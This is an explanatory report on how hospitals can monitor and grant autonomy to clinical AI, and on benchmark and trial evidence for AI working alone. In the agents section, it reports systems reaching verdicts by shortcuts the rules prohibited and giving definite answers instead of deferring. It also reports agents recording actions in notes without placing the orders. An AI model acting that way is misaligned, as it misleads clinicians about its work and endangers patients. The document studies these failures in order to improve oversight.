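NHS England sets more specific requirements for organizations that adopt AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations. *One note in three* (2026) reports that these organizations must obtain the supplier's error and omission rates and continually audit their own clinical documentation. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and that classification relies on the clinician's review. Evidence that clinicians were approving notes without reading them would therefore undermine the case for regulating scribes so lightly.

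### What to count

Monitoring needs a log of what the AI produced and what the clinician did with it. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes one that records the inputs, output, time, model version and clinician's interaction for every result. Clinicians can also enter a corrected answer and what happened next, and those who rate a result negatively get a fixed set of questions about why. A hospital can calculate most of the following figures from a log like this.

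| Figure | What it is good for | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review time per case | Finding approvals too quick to involve reading | A screen left open during a phone call |
| Edit rate | Finding drafts that create extra work | A corrected comma counts the same as a corrected dose |
| Override rate | Noticing a sudden change | Whether the AI or the reviewer changed |
| Escalation rate | Planning how many clinicians to have available | Cases the AI should have passed on but did not |
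| Concordance | Choosing cases for a third opinion | Errors the AI and the clinician share |
| Harm reports | Learning how serious failures happen | Harm that nobody noticed or linked to the AI |
| Results by patient group | Finding people the system serves badly | Problems in groups with very few cases |

Average review time is particularly misleading. If a doctor spends 12 minutes on each of 20 cases and 20 seconds on each of 20 others, the average is about six minutes, which seems acceptable even though no review took close to six minutes. A more useful measure is the number of approvals made faster than anyone could read the text. At about 240 words a minute, a 480-word note takes two minutes to read, so a doctor who approved it after 15 seconds did not read all of it.

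Judging whether an AI escalates enough cases requires checking the ones it handled itself. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 patient messages and escalates 50, and clinicians agree that 40 of those needed a person. A clinician then reads a random 200 of the other 950 and finds two that the AI should have escalated. That suggests the AI missed about 10 cases, so it escalated roughly 80% of the messages that needed it. Because this estimate is based on only two missed messages, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 97%.

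Harm reports arrive late and miss many cases. A patient who faints at home may never connect the fainting with a refill that an AI approved. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that complaints and sentinel events (the most serious patient-safety incidents) are unlikely to be enough on their own. The reports are still worth collecting, especially across hospitals, because a failure that occurs once a year in each of 50 hospitals looks like bad luck in any one of them. In August 2026, the patient-safety organization ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A rise in reports after a hospital joins such a network may only mean that staff have started reporting.

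An AI system can also remain accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns. If 10% of a clinic's patients need an interpreter, and the AI's accuracy for them drops from 97% to 79% while staying at 97% for everyone else, overall accuracy falls only to 95.2%. For this reason, the PACS-AI platform recalculates performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and scanning method. Hospitals should break down the catch rate the same way, since reviewers may also be worse at spotting errors about patients they know less well.

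### Concordance is not safety

Concordance is the share of cases in which the AI and a clinician reach the same decision. It is attractive because it is easy to measure and usually high, but when most cases are routine, even poor software can score well. If 5 of every 1,000 refill requests are dangerous to approve, software that approves every request will agree with a perfect doctor 99.5% of the time.

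The AI and the clinician can also agree on a wrong answer, as in the chest pain example. Concordance is better evidence if clinicians commit to a decision before seeing the AI's, at least on a sample of cases.

Disagreements also differ in severity. Suppose two systems each disagree with doctors in 4 of 250 cases, for a concordance of 98.4%. One system's four disagreements are about whether to give a 30-day or a 90-day supply. The other system would have renewed a drug for four patients whose kidneys could no longer clear it. The first system might be ready for more independence, but the second should not be renewing that drug at all.

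Someone therefore has to examine each disagreement, decide who was right and rate the possible harm. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes an NHS trust that studied disagreements between clinicians and AI while introducing a fracture-detection system, then used what it learned to write a readiness checklist for later AI projects. Reviewing disagreements is slow, but they are a small share of cases and probably the most informative. The hospital should also review a random sample of agreements, because reviewing only disagreements misses the errors that the clinician and the AI both made.

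### Planted errors

A falling override rate is the figure most likely to mislead a hospital, because it looks like progress. Suppose an AI makes 100 harmful errors in 1,000 drafts, and reviewers catch and override 60 of them. Three months later, they override 30 in 1,000 drafts. The table shows two possible explanations, ignoring overrides of sound drafts.

| | Harmful errors | Overrides | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
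| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| Later, if the AI improved | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 |
| Later, if the reviewers tired | 100 | 30 | 30% | 70 |

The override rate can be the same whether the number of errors that get through has halved or nearly doubled. Review time may help distinguish the two cases, but clinicians can legitimately speed up as they get used to a system.

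A hospital can distinguish between the explanations by planting errors, because it knows how many it planted. Airport security does the same with software that adds the image of a weapon to a bag's X-ray to see whether the screener notices. If hospital reviewers still catch about 60% of planted errors, the AI has probably improved. If they catch about 30%, the reviewers have gotten worse.

To run such an audit, a hospital could:

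1. Collect errors the AI has really made, including omissions, and have clinicians rate how severe each would be.
2. Put them into copies of closed cases, so that no real patient waits for an answer, and mix these into the ordinary review queue.
3. Block the software from sending or filing anything from a planted case, whatever the reviewer clicks.
4. Show the reviewer the error immediately after the decision.
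5. Record catches by severity and type of error, along with the time of day and the length of the queue.

If reviewers catch 26 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 79%. The hospital can conclude that its reviewers miss a substantial share of errors, but not that they are better than a neighboring hospital's reviewers who caught 22. If the hospital compares two periods, 40 errors in each are usually enough to detect a fall from 60% to 30%. Detecting a fall from 65% to 55% with the same reliability takes about 375 in each. If ten clinicians share the 40 errors, each sees four, which is far too few to rank them.

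Reviewers may resent being tricked with planted errors, and a clinician who expects tests may read more carefully than usual, which would make the catch rate look better than it is. Planting errors too often inflates the rate further, because common errors are easier to notice than rare ones. Hospitals should tell staff that audits happen without saying when, and keep the results out of disciplinary files. Forty cases at 12 minutes each also take eight hours of clinicians' time, which is a small amount for the only direct measurement of whether review catches errors.

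Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the AI's real errors. As a check, a second clinician with more time can review a random sample of approved outputs for errors the first clinician missed.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose a hospital reviews 250 AI decisions, finds no serious errors and wants to let the AI act alone. If the true rate of serious errors were 1.2%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 250 cases. By the usual convention, any rate up to 1.2% is compatible with the result. Dividing three by the number of cases reviewed without a serious error gives an approximate value for this upper limit.

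| What reviewers found | Observed rate | True rate could be as high as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No serious errors in 250 cases | 0% | about 1.2% |
| No serious errors in 1,250 cases | 0% | about 0.24% |
| 4 disagreements in 250 cases | 1.6% | about 4% |

For a clinic that handles 1,000 renewals a month, there could be up to 12 serious errors a month at the rate in the first row, and up to two or three at the rate in the second. A clean record in 250 cases is not enough to judge whether that is acceptable, which depends on how bad the errors are and how well patients do under the present arrangement.

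The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every serious error. If they catch only 65%, the upper limit on the serious error rate after 250 cases with none found rises from 1.2% to about 1.8%. The calculation also assumes that the cases resemble those the AI will handle later. If only 25 of the 250 patients were over 80, finding no serious errors among them is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 11% in that age group.

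The hospital must also set the number of cases in advance. An AI with a true error rate of 1.2% has about a 40% chance of getting through at least one batch of 250 cases without an error in ten attempts, so an error-free batch is weak evidence of a low error rate if the vendor kept testing until it got one.

Sampling is even weaker once the AI acts alone. Suppose 5 of the clinic's 1,000 monthly renewals are harmful and a pharmacist checks a random 10%. The sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. On average, one would take more than two months to appear, and the AI would have made about 12 harmful renewals by then. If the pharmacist recognizes only 65% of harmful renewals, the monthly chance of finding one falls to about 29%. For a 95% chance of including at least one in a month's sample, the pharmacist would have to check about 450 renewals, which removes much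 of the reason for using the AI.

Choosing cases by risk makes the checks much more likely to catch a harmful renewal in the sample. Suppose 200 of the renewals are for patients with kidney disease or many medications, and four of the five harmful ones are in that group. If the pharmacist spends 80 of the 100 checks on these patients and 20 on everyone else, the chance of including at least one harmful renewal rises to about 88%. The 20 random checks matter because the hospital may be wrong about which patients are at higher risk.

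*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) similarly advises professionals to ask how often people review an AI's conversations, how people choose which ones to review, and what happens when they find a problem. It warns that ad hoc review misses important failures, while reviewing every message causes fatigue.

### When to loosen, tighten or stop

Before giving an AI more independence, a hospital should have an error rate whose upper limit it can accept, separate results for the main patient groups, and evidence that the AI escalates the right cases. It can test escalation with invented patients, such as one with a dangerously high potassium result who requests a refill. Loosening supervision in stages, as Utah's renewal pilot does, limits the harm if the evidence was misleading. The hospital should also have clinicians continue to review a random sample of cases, because it can't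 measure overrides or concordance without these reviews.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* compares monitoring AI to how hospitals evaluate doctors, who get a focused evaluation when they are new or a concern arises and a lighter, ongoing one otherwise. The comparison suggests returning an AI to close review whenever earlier evidence about it may no longer apply. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what would trigger suspension, revalidation or retirement. The following triggers would suit most systems that prepare or carry out clinical actions.

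| Trigger | Immediate response | Evidence needed to restore the permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model, its instructions or its data feed changes | A clinician approves every case again | The new version passes a fixed set of old cases, including past errors, and then a new run of reviewed cases |
| The patients change, for example when a new clinic joins | The AI acts alone only for the original population | Separate results for the new patients |
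| A reviewer misses a planted error of high severity | A second clinician checks that type of action, or the AI goes back to advice only | The hospital finds the cause, fixes it and repeats the audit |
| The AI contributes to serious harm or a near miss | The AI stops performing that action | An investigation shows how it happened and that the fix works |
| The monitoring log stops working | The AI stops acting alone | The log works again and someone has checked the gap |

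Model updates are the easiest trigger to miss, because a vendor can change a model without changing anything on the clinician's screen. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* therefore advises institutions to keep their own record of the deployed version. Contracts should require notice of every change and let the hospital go back to the previous version. An AI can also get worse without an update. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists possible causes, including changes in coding systems, devices and disease prevalence.

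The planted-error trigger is the most debatable, since a missed planted error is the reviewer's failure, not the AI's. But if the AI's permission depends on a clinician catching its mistakes, a miss weakens the justification for that permission. Even good reviewers will set off the trigger regularly. Reviewers who catch 90% of severe errors have about a 65% chance of missing at least one in an audit that includes ten. For actions that could kill a patient, such frequent interruptions seem acceptable. For less dangerous actions, a hospital could reasonably wait for a second miss or for the catch rate to fall below a minimum it set beforehand.

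Someone also has to do the work when the AI stops. If a clinician needs three minutes for each renewal, 1,000 renewals a month take 50 hours. The hospital should identify who would work those hours before it grants the permission, and name a person who can suspend the AI without waiting for a committee to meet.

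## How well AI does clinical work without a clinician in tests and trials

When an AI works alone, no reviewer lowers or raises the error rate that patients face. Researchers have tested AI alone on written cases, actors playing patients, simulated patient records and, occasionally, real patients. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models now outscore most physicians on structured clinical evaluations, but nearly half of clinical AI studies still rely on simulated scenarios instead of real patient data. In a November review of clinical AI agents, Ardic (2026) found mostly technical validation and proofs of concept, with little prospective testing in routine care.

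Most of the systems in the published trials are also out of date, because a trial can take a year or more to run and publish, and developers release new models every few months. So the results below probably understate what current models can do. But many of the doubts about this evidence concern study design, and using a newer model would not resolve those.

### Written cases

In the best-known comparison, published in JAMA Network Open in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six written cases based on real patients. Half of the physicians could use OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023. Physicians scored 74% for diagnostic reasoning without the AI and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

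Six cases are very few, but a larger trial with a newer model had a similar result. Wu and colleagues ran it in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, released the month before, and physicians with access to the model still scored below the leading models working alone. One reason may be that the physicians made little use of it. Those who consulted it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and some who had access never used it. The trial fairly represents what happens when a hospital buys a chatbot and gives doctors no guidance on using it. It is weaker evidence of what a doctor and an AI could achieve with a well-organized way of working together, although sending more messages was not associated with better plans.

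The AI's lead may also come partly from writing more down. Wu and colleagues scored each plan against a list of actions that included counseling and follow-up. A doctor who would tell any patient to come back if a fever returns may not write that down in a study. The researchers gave physicians and AI nearly identical instructions to be complete, but acknowledge that both may have seen some of these actions as outside the task.

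OpenAI has reported a similar lead on its own benchmark, HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, while answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The same model still outscored the physicians outside that product, at 48.1, but xAI's Grok 4.20 did not, at 36.1. OpenAI made both the test and the winning product, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.

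Whoever writes up a clinical case has already done part of the clinical work by choosing which facts to include. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* describes a test that partly addresses this problem. Researchers gave 21 general-purpose models 29 published cases in stages, starting with age, sex and symptoms and adding examination findings and laboratory results later. Their score penalizes a model that does well at one stage and badly at another, because a weak stage may not show in an average. The models still did not have to decide what to examine or record the findings correctly themselves.

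### Harm instead of accuracy

An average score can also hide the few answers that would badly hurt someone. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, NOHARM, to count such answers. It uses 100 electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions on a nine-point scale, from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. An AI's answer had potential for severe harm if it recommended an action that all three considered severely harmful, or left out one that all three considered severely harmful to omit.

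In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her next dose was two weeks away, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Both answers read like competent medical advice, and a patient could not tell which one could be fatal.

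In tests in May and June 2026, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across AI systems. Four clinical products that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. Most of the severe errors were omissions, but the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. This standard is too strict for an AI that assists a doctor, who would add an obvious blood test when reading the plan, but it seems about right for an autonomous AI, because nobody would order a test that the plan only implied.

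The researchers also scored an imaginary system that recommended nothing at all. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, worse than every model they tested. They conclude that the risk of harm from AI has to be compared with the care the patient would otherwise get. For someone who would wait months for a specialist, even a mediocre model might be an improvement. But few of these patients would get no care, because they already had a primary care doctor who was competent enough to ask a specialist. The fair comparison is with that doctor's plan while the patient waits.

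Specialists approved ten variations of each case, with changes that should not have affected the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on these variations than on the original cases. An AI that passes a test on one version of a case may therefore fail when a patient describes the same problem differently, which matters for any hospital thinking of removing the reviewer.

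Advice could improve when one model revised another's answer, but only if the final reviewer was a strong model. Reviewing an answer from another company's model worked better than self-review by an average of 2.6 points, probably because different models make somewhat different mistakes. A second AI could take over some of the checking that clinicians do now, at least where the error is visible in the text.

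NOHARM's percentages don't predict how many patients an AI would injure. The cases were mostly low-urgency outpatient puzzles, the raters came largely from academic hospitals, and the researchers added clarifying details wherever a case was hard to interpret. Adding those details was reasonable, but it filled in some of the missing information that makes real cases dangerous.

### Consultations and management over several visits

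In simulated consultations, the AI has to ask for the facts it needs. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 primary care physicians with the first version of AMIE, which was built on Google's PaLM 2 model from 2023. Patient actors played 159 scenarios by text chat, and AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. When the researchers gave AMIE transcripts of the physicians' interviews, it was about as accurate as it had been with its own. The physicians had collected the information they needed, but AMIE was better at interpreting it. If that holds in practice, a clinic could get much of the diagnostic benefit by having the AI read the doctor's interview, without having it interview the patient.

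*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) extended AMIE from diagnosis to treatment over several visits, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. Nature published the final version in June 2026. One part of the system talks to the patient and answers within seconds. Another searches a library of 627 clinical guidelines, reads about six of them in full, drafts four management plans and merges the plans into one with citations.

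Patient actors took 100 scenarios through three visits each, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians in Canada and India. The physicians had the same library. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE rated the results, and the 2025 preprint includes these figures:

| What the specialists judged | AMIE | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan appropriate overall, first visit | 88% | 74% |
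| Treatments appropriate, second visit | 85% | 71% |
| Treatments precise enough, third visit | 91% | 70% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines, third visit | 93% | 81% |
| No inappropriate tests, third visit | 83% | 86% |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. The trial's formal conclusion is that AMIE's management was no worse than the physicians'. AMIE's clear advantages were in precision and in following guidelines, but there are reasons to give both less weight.

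In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol gives an example of the difference in precision. A physician wrote that the patient should get an antibiotic, while AMIE named amoxicillin, gave the dose and duration, and added a check for penicillin allergy. In a real clinic, the ordering software would have made the physician choose a drug and a dose, so some of this gap comes from having doctors type their plans as free text.

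The trial's scenarios came from the same British guidelines that AMIE could consult, and the physicians practiced outside Britain. Topol, a cardiologist, adds that many guidelines rest on expert opinion and fit most patients but not all. A doctor who departs from a guideline because the patient cannot afford the recommended drug may be giving better care but would lose points in this trial.

Palepu and colleagues also wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. On the harder ones, AMIE answered 57.9% correctly and physicians 47.8%, with drug references available to both. The researchers picked questions that Gemini could not answer without the drug's label, so they are harder than everyday prescribing. Still, both made so many errors with references available that neither AMIE nor the physicians should choose unfamiliar drugs alone.

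Nature published a paper on a second system, MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), at the same time. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how Jakob Kather's team rebuilt more than 500 real emergency cases in a simulated hospital record. MIRA could question a virtual patient, order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule procedures and decide whether to admit the patient, choosing from more than 85,000 possible actions. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

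MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of cases correctly and the physicians 78.1%. Topol says the comparison group was four board-certified physicians, while Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, mentions a panel of six. With either number, a few unusually good or bad doctors could have changed the result. The cases also covered only eight diagnoses. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) quotes Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who points out that MIRA's lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis. The gap was smallest for pneumonia and urinary infections, which were the hardest for both MIRA and the physicians and are far more common reasons to visit an emergency department. MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests, which may explain some of its accuracy.

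MIRA's treatment results are harder to interpret. Of the 468 drugs it prescribed, 99.8% were correct for indication and safety, so about one was wrong. With that many prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%. MIRA chose the correct procedure 53.5% of the time, and the physicians did so 38.3% of the time. Board-certified doctors do not get most emergency procedures wrong at work, so they presumably struggled more with the simulator than with the medicine. If so, the simulator may have lowered their other scores too.

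MIRA's virtual patient was another AI, which answered from the notes in the real patient's record. It could reveal only what a human doctor had asked about and written down. If the doctor had never asked about a recent flight, MIRA couldn't learn about one by asking. The examination findings also came from those notes. So although MIRA worked alone in the simulation, it relied on information a clinician had gathered years earlier.

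Midhun Parakkal Unni, also at Sheffield, says GPT-4o may have been trained on papers based on the same public database of hospital records. Kather compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and says physicians will always be responsible.

### Agents working in the patient record

An AI that acts alone also has to carry out its decisions in hospital software. Benchmark results for this vary widely with the length of the tasks.

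Stanford's MedAgentBench mostly tests single steps, such as finding one laboratory value or placing one order. Stanford HAI's *Stanford develops real-world benchmarks for healthcare AI agents* reports that the best model in the original results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (2024), completed 69.67% of tasks. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 later reached 91%, and 98% with a memory component. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94.0% for a specialized healthcare model and 93.7% for the strongest general one. The specialized model's developers found that the underlying model had often picked the right action but filled in the order incorrectly, for example by leaving out a required field. The record system rejects such orders, so these errors can be detected.

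*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine many steps. Its 100 tasks are adapted from real consultations at Stanford, and each takes about 27 actions in a copy of a patient record. In one example on the benchmark's website, a patient whose adrenal glands make too little hormone reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure. The agent has to find the current hydrocortisone dose and recent results, recognize that the dose is low, propose a new one, create a cardiology referral, plan for the case where the new dose doesn't work, and document all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints in the recorded attempt.

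Newer models do no better on *KlinikeBench* (September 2026), a harsher test with 333 tasks. To complete a task, the model has to ask the essential questions, use every required tool and reach the diagnosis. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5 from April 2026, completed 46.3% of the tasks.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedAgentBench | Mostly single steps in a record | 94–98% for recent systems |
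| PhysicianBench | A whole consultation, including orders and notes | 46.3%, GPT-5.5 |
| KlinikeBench, diagnosis only | Name the right diagnosis | 90.7%, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 |
| KlinikeBench, everything required | Diagnosis, essential questions and tools | 29.4%, Claude Opus 5 |

The low scores partly reflect strict marking, because a model fails the whole task if it misses one checkpoint. PhysicianBench has an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task. A model that passed each one 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 46% of tasks, so GPT-5.5 may be doing most of each task properly. Liu and colleagues did not have physicians attempt the same tasks, and busy doctors would surely miss some checkpoints too, so the low scores are not evidence that doctors would do better.

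GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom reached a wrong conclusion. They tended to get the clinical problem right but leave out something specific, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When they failed to carry out an action, it was usually because they had written it in the note but never created the order. A note that records a cardiology referral, for example, looks complete even if nobody has requested the appointment the patient is waiting for. A missing order, unlike a badly formed one, produces no error message. Hospitals can guard against this at low cost with software that compares the actions in each note with the orders in the record.

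GPT-5.5 completed 57.4% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 28% all three times, so on roughly three tasks in ten it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. One successful vendor demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable, and a hospital should run the same case several times before trusting an agent with it.

Other benchmarks find weaknesses that matter more when no clinician checks the AI's work. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), agents were good at building prediction models from patient data but struggled to find errors scattered across eight tables with more than 800,000 rows. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) reports that 16 systems gave definite answers when the record justified only deferring the decision, and sometimes reached the right verdict by a shortcut that the rules prohibited. An AI that seldom flags an insufficient record will also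 seldom escalate, so a safety plan that depends on escalation would fail in the cases that need it.

*ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on managing hospital stays in stages, with the models asking for information before each set of decisions. The best model scored 0.31, where 1 means choosing exactly the reference diagnoses, drugs and procedures. A perfect score is unrealistic because two good doctors would also differ on some of those choices, but 0.31 is still far from agreement with the reference choices.

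Administrative work isn't much easier. In *MedHarnessBench*, published in October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 had the best initial result on 135 administrative tasks, scoring 34.1% on a measure that normally gives credit if any of three attempts succeeds. The software around a model also matters. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max rose from 25.2% to 48.1% when the researchers ran it inside software designed for medical work. A hospital therefore has to test the product it is buying, since the underlying model's score could be far too high or too low.

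### Real patients and the public

Very few studies have compared a language model's decisions with the care real patients received. The most informative is the Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues, which used Gemini 2.5 models from 2025. AMIE roughly matched the clinicians, except that the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. Xing notes that the Nature paper on disease management used simulation again and did not address this difference.

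The clinicians in Boston said AMIE's transcripts and summaries were like the work of a third-year medical student, and often more detailed than a standard intake note. They said they could spend the visit verifying and discussing information instead of collecting it. They valued AMIE as preparation for a visit, which does not mean they wanted it to replace the visit. Every patient went on to see a clinician, so the study also cannot show what would have happened to patients who had only AMIE's advice.

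Decisions that experts rate as better may not lead to better health. In the later Penda trial in Kenya, AI Consult improved experts' ratings of care without clearly reducing treatment failures. Testing whether an AI's decisions affect patients' health takes a very large study, and none of the studies of AI working alone described here tested this.

Members of the public already use chatbots without a clinician, and the evidence on this use is less favorable than the benchmark results. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they would seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

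When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without the models. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always accept its correct suggestions.

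The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. Newer models also ask more questions. In the KlinikeBench test, Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the questions it was supposed to ask, though simulated patients may answer more readily than real ones. In simulations by Tu and colleagues, the first AMIE diagnosed less accurately when the patient had limited English, so the people who find it hardest to reach a doctor could also get the worst advice from a chatbot. For anyone buying a triage chatbot, a score based on complete descriptions is no substitute for testing it with people like the clinic's own patients.

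### Does required review make care worse?

One reading of this evidence is that compulsory review has become a risk to patients. On written cases, GPT-4 and later GPT-5.4 did better alone than doctors who had their help. In the trial of guardrailed AMIE, physicians' edits made the diagnosis worse more often than better. If a system does a defined task better alone than with a reviewer, requiring review delays patients' care and adds errors to it. People who hold this view can also point out that newer models are better than the ones tested, while physicians are much the same as they were in 2024.

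The opposite reading is that none of these tests includes the hardest part of clinical work, noticing what is not in the file. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) warns that many claims of superhuman performance rest on narrow benchmarks without the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care. In practice, a nurse may see that a patient with a normal blood test is gray and sweating, or a doctor may wonder why a man who never comes to the clinic has come today. A written case either supplies such facts in an easily usable form or leaves them out for both the physician and the AI. This removes the physician's main advantage, so the finding that AI alone outperforms a physician using AI is partly a result of the test design.

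This second argument is persuasive, but it does not support review as most hospitals practice it. A doctor who approves an AI's plan from a screen cannot see the gray, sweating patient either. The argument supports having someone meet or telephone the patient, and that person need not be the one who signs off on the plan. The first argument is most convincing for tasks where the file contains the facts needed to decide. Renewing a stable prescription with recent blood results may be such a task, but assessing new chest pain is not, however well an AI scores on written cases.

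The two sides would still disagree about the many tasks in between, and the existing studies cannot settle that. Topol proposes randomizing patients to AI alone, clinicians alone or both together, and comparing their outcomes. He does not expect such a trial soon, because it would be hard to fund and the models are still improving quickly. It would also have to be very large to measure how well each group handles emergencies. Suppose one urgent care patient in 200 has a dangerous condition that looks harmless, clinicians miss 10% of these cases, and AI misses 5%. To detect that difference reliably, each group would need about 435 patients with such a condition, or about 87,000 patients in total.

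A hospital can get some evidence sooner by running the AI silently. The AI records a decision for every patient before the clinician enters one, nobody sees the AI's decision, and staff check a month later how the patients did. If the AI would have sent home someone who turned out to have a heart attack, the hospital finds out without harming anyone. The AI has to work only from what patients and triage staff provide at the start, because if it can read the clinician's findings first, the test measures a much easier task than working alone.

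## AI systems allowed to act without a clinician approving each case

A few AI systems are already allowed to make clinical decisions that take effect without a clinician approving each case. In the United States and Europe, a handful are allowed under device rules to answer one question about one kind of image, after studies of that exact question. Utah has instead suspended some of its licensing rules so that companies can let AI prescribe, and it is gathering much of the evidence while patients use the systems.

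### One question about one kind of image

In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs first.

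Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) ran the trial behind that decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. An independent reading center determined which patients had the disease, using more detailed images than the AI had. The trial therefore tested the system against the presence of disease, which is better evidence than agreement with another clinician.

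The AI test can be useful even though it misses one in eight cases of diabetic eye disease, because the disease usually progresses slowly and many people with diabetes never get an eye exam. In a trial with young patients, Wolf and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered the AI test during a diabetes visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an exam within six months. A clear result does not replace a full eye exam, because the software does not look for other conditions such as glaucoma.

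Two competing systems have since received US authorization, and insurers have had a billing code for such tests since 2021. Use grew slowly at first. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 claims using the code in a large US insurance database by mid-2023, although about 38 million people in the US have diabetes.

In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received approval in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident they are normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran it on 1,529 past X-rays from Danish hospitals, 1,100 of them abnormal. It would have reported 130 as normal. Of these, 120 were normal (7.8% of all the X-rays) and 10 were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. At a clinic whose patients are mostly healthy, ChestLink would save more work, and a smaller share of the X-rays it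 cleared would be abnormal.

The largest trial was in breast screening, but the AI in it did not act alone. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's marks on suspicious areas, and they decided which women to call back.

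In the final results, published in the Lancet in early 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the group that had ordinary screening. This met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Earlier results showed that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. This is strong evidence for replacing the second reader on most mammograms. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial does not show what would happen without the first reader.

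### How an AI renewal works in Utah

Utah set up its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, a program that suspends some rules so that companies can test products under supervision. The sandbox's best-known participant is Doctronic, which already ran a medical chatbot and sold $39 video visits with doctors. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, the signed version of their agreement. The state and the company signed it in October 2025 and announced it the following January.

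Under the agreement, a renewal has five steps:

1. The patient opens an account, and an outside company verifies their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The AI checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
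4. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had.
5. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates to a doctor.

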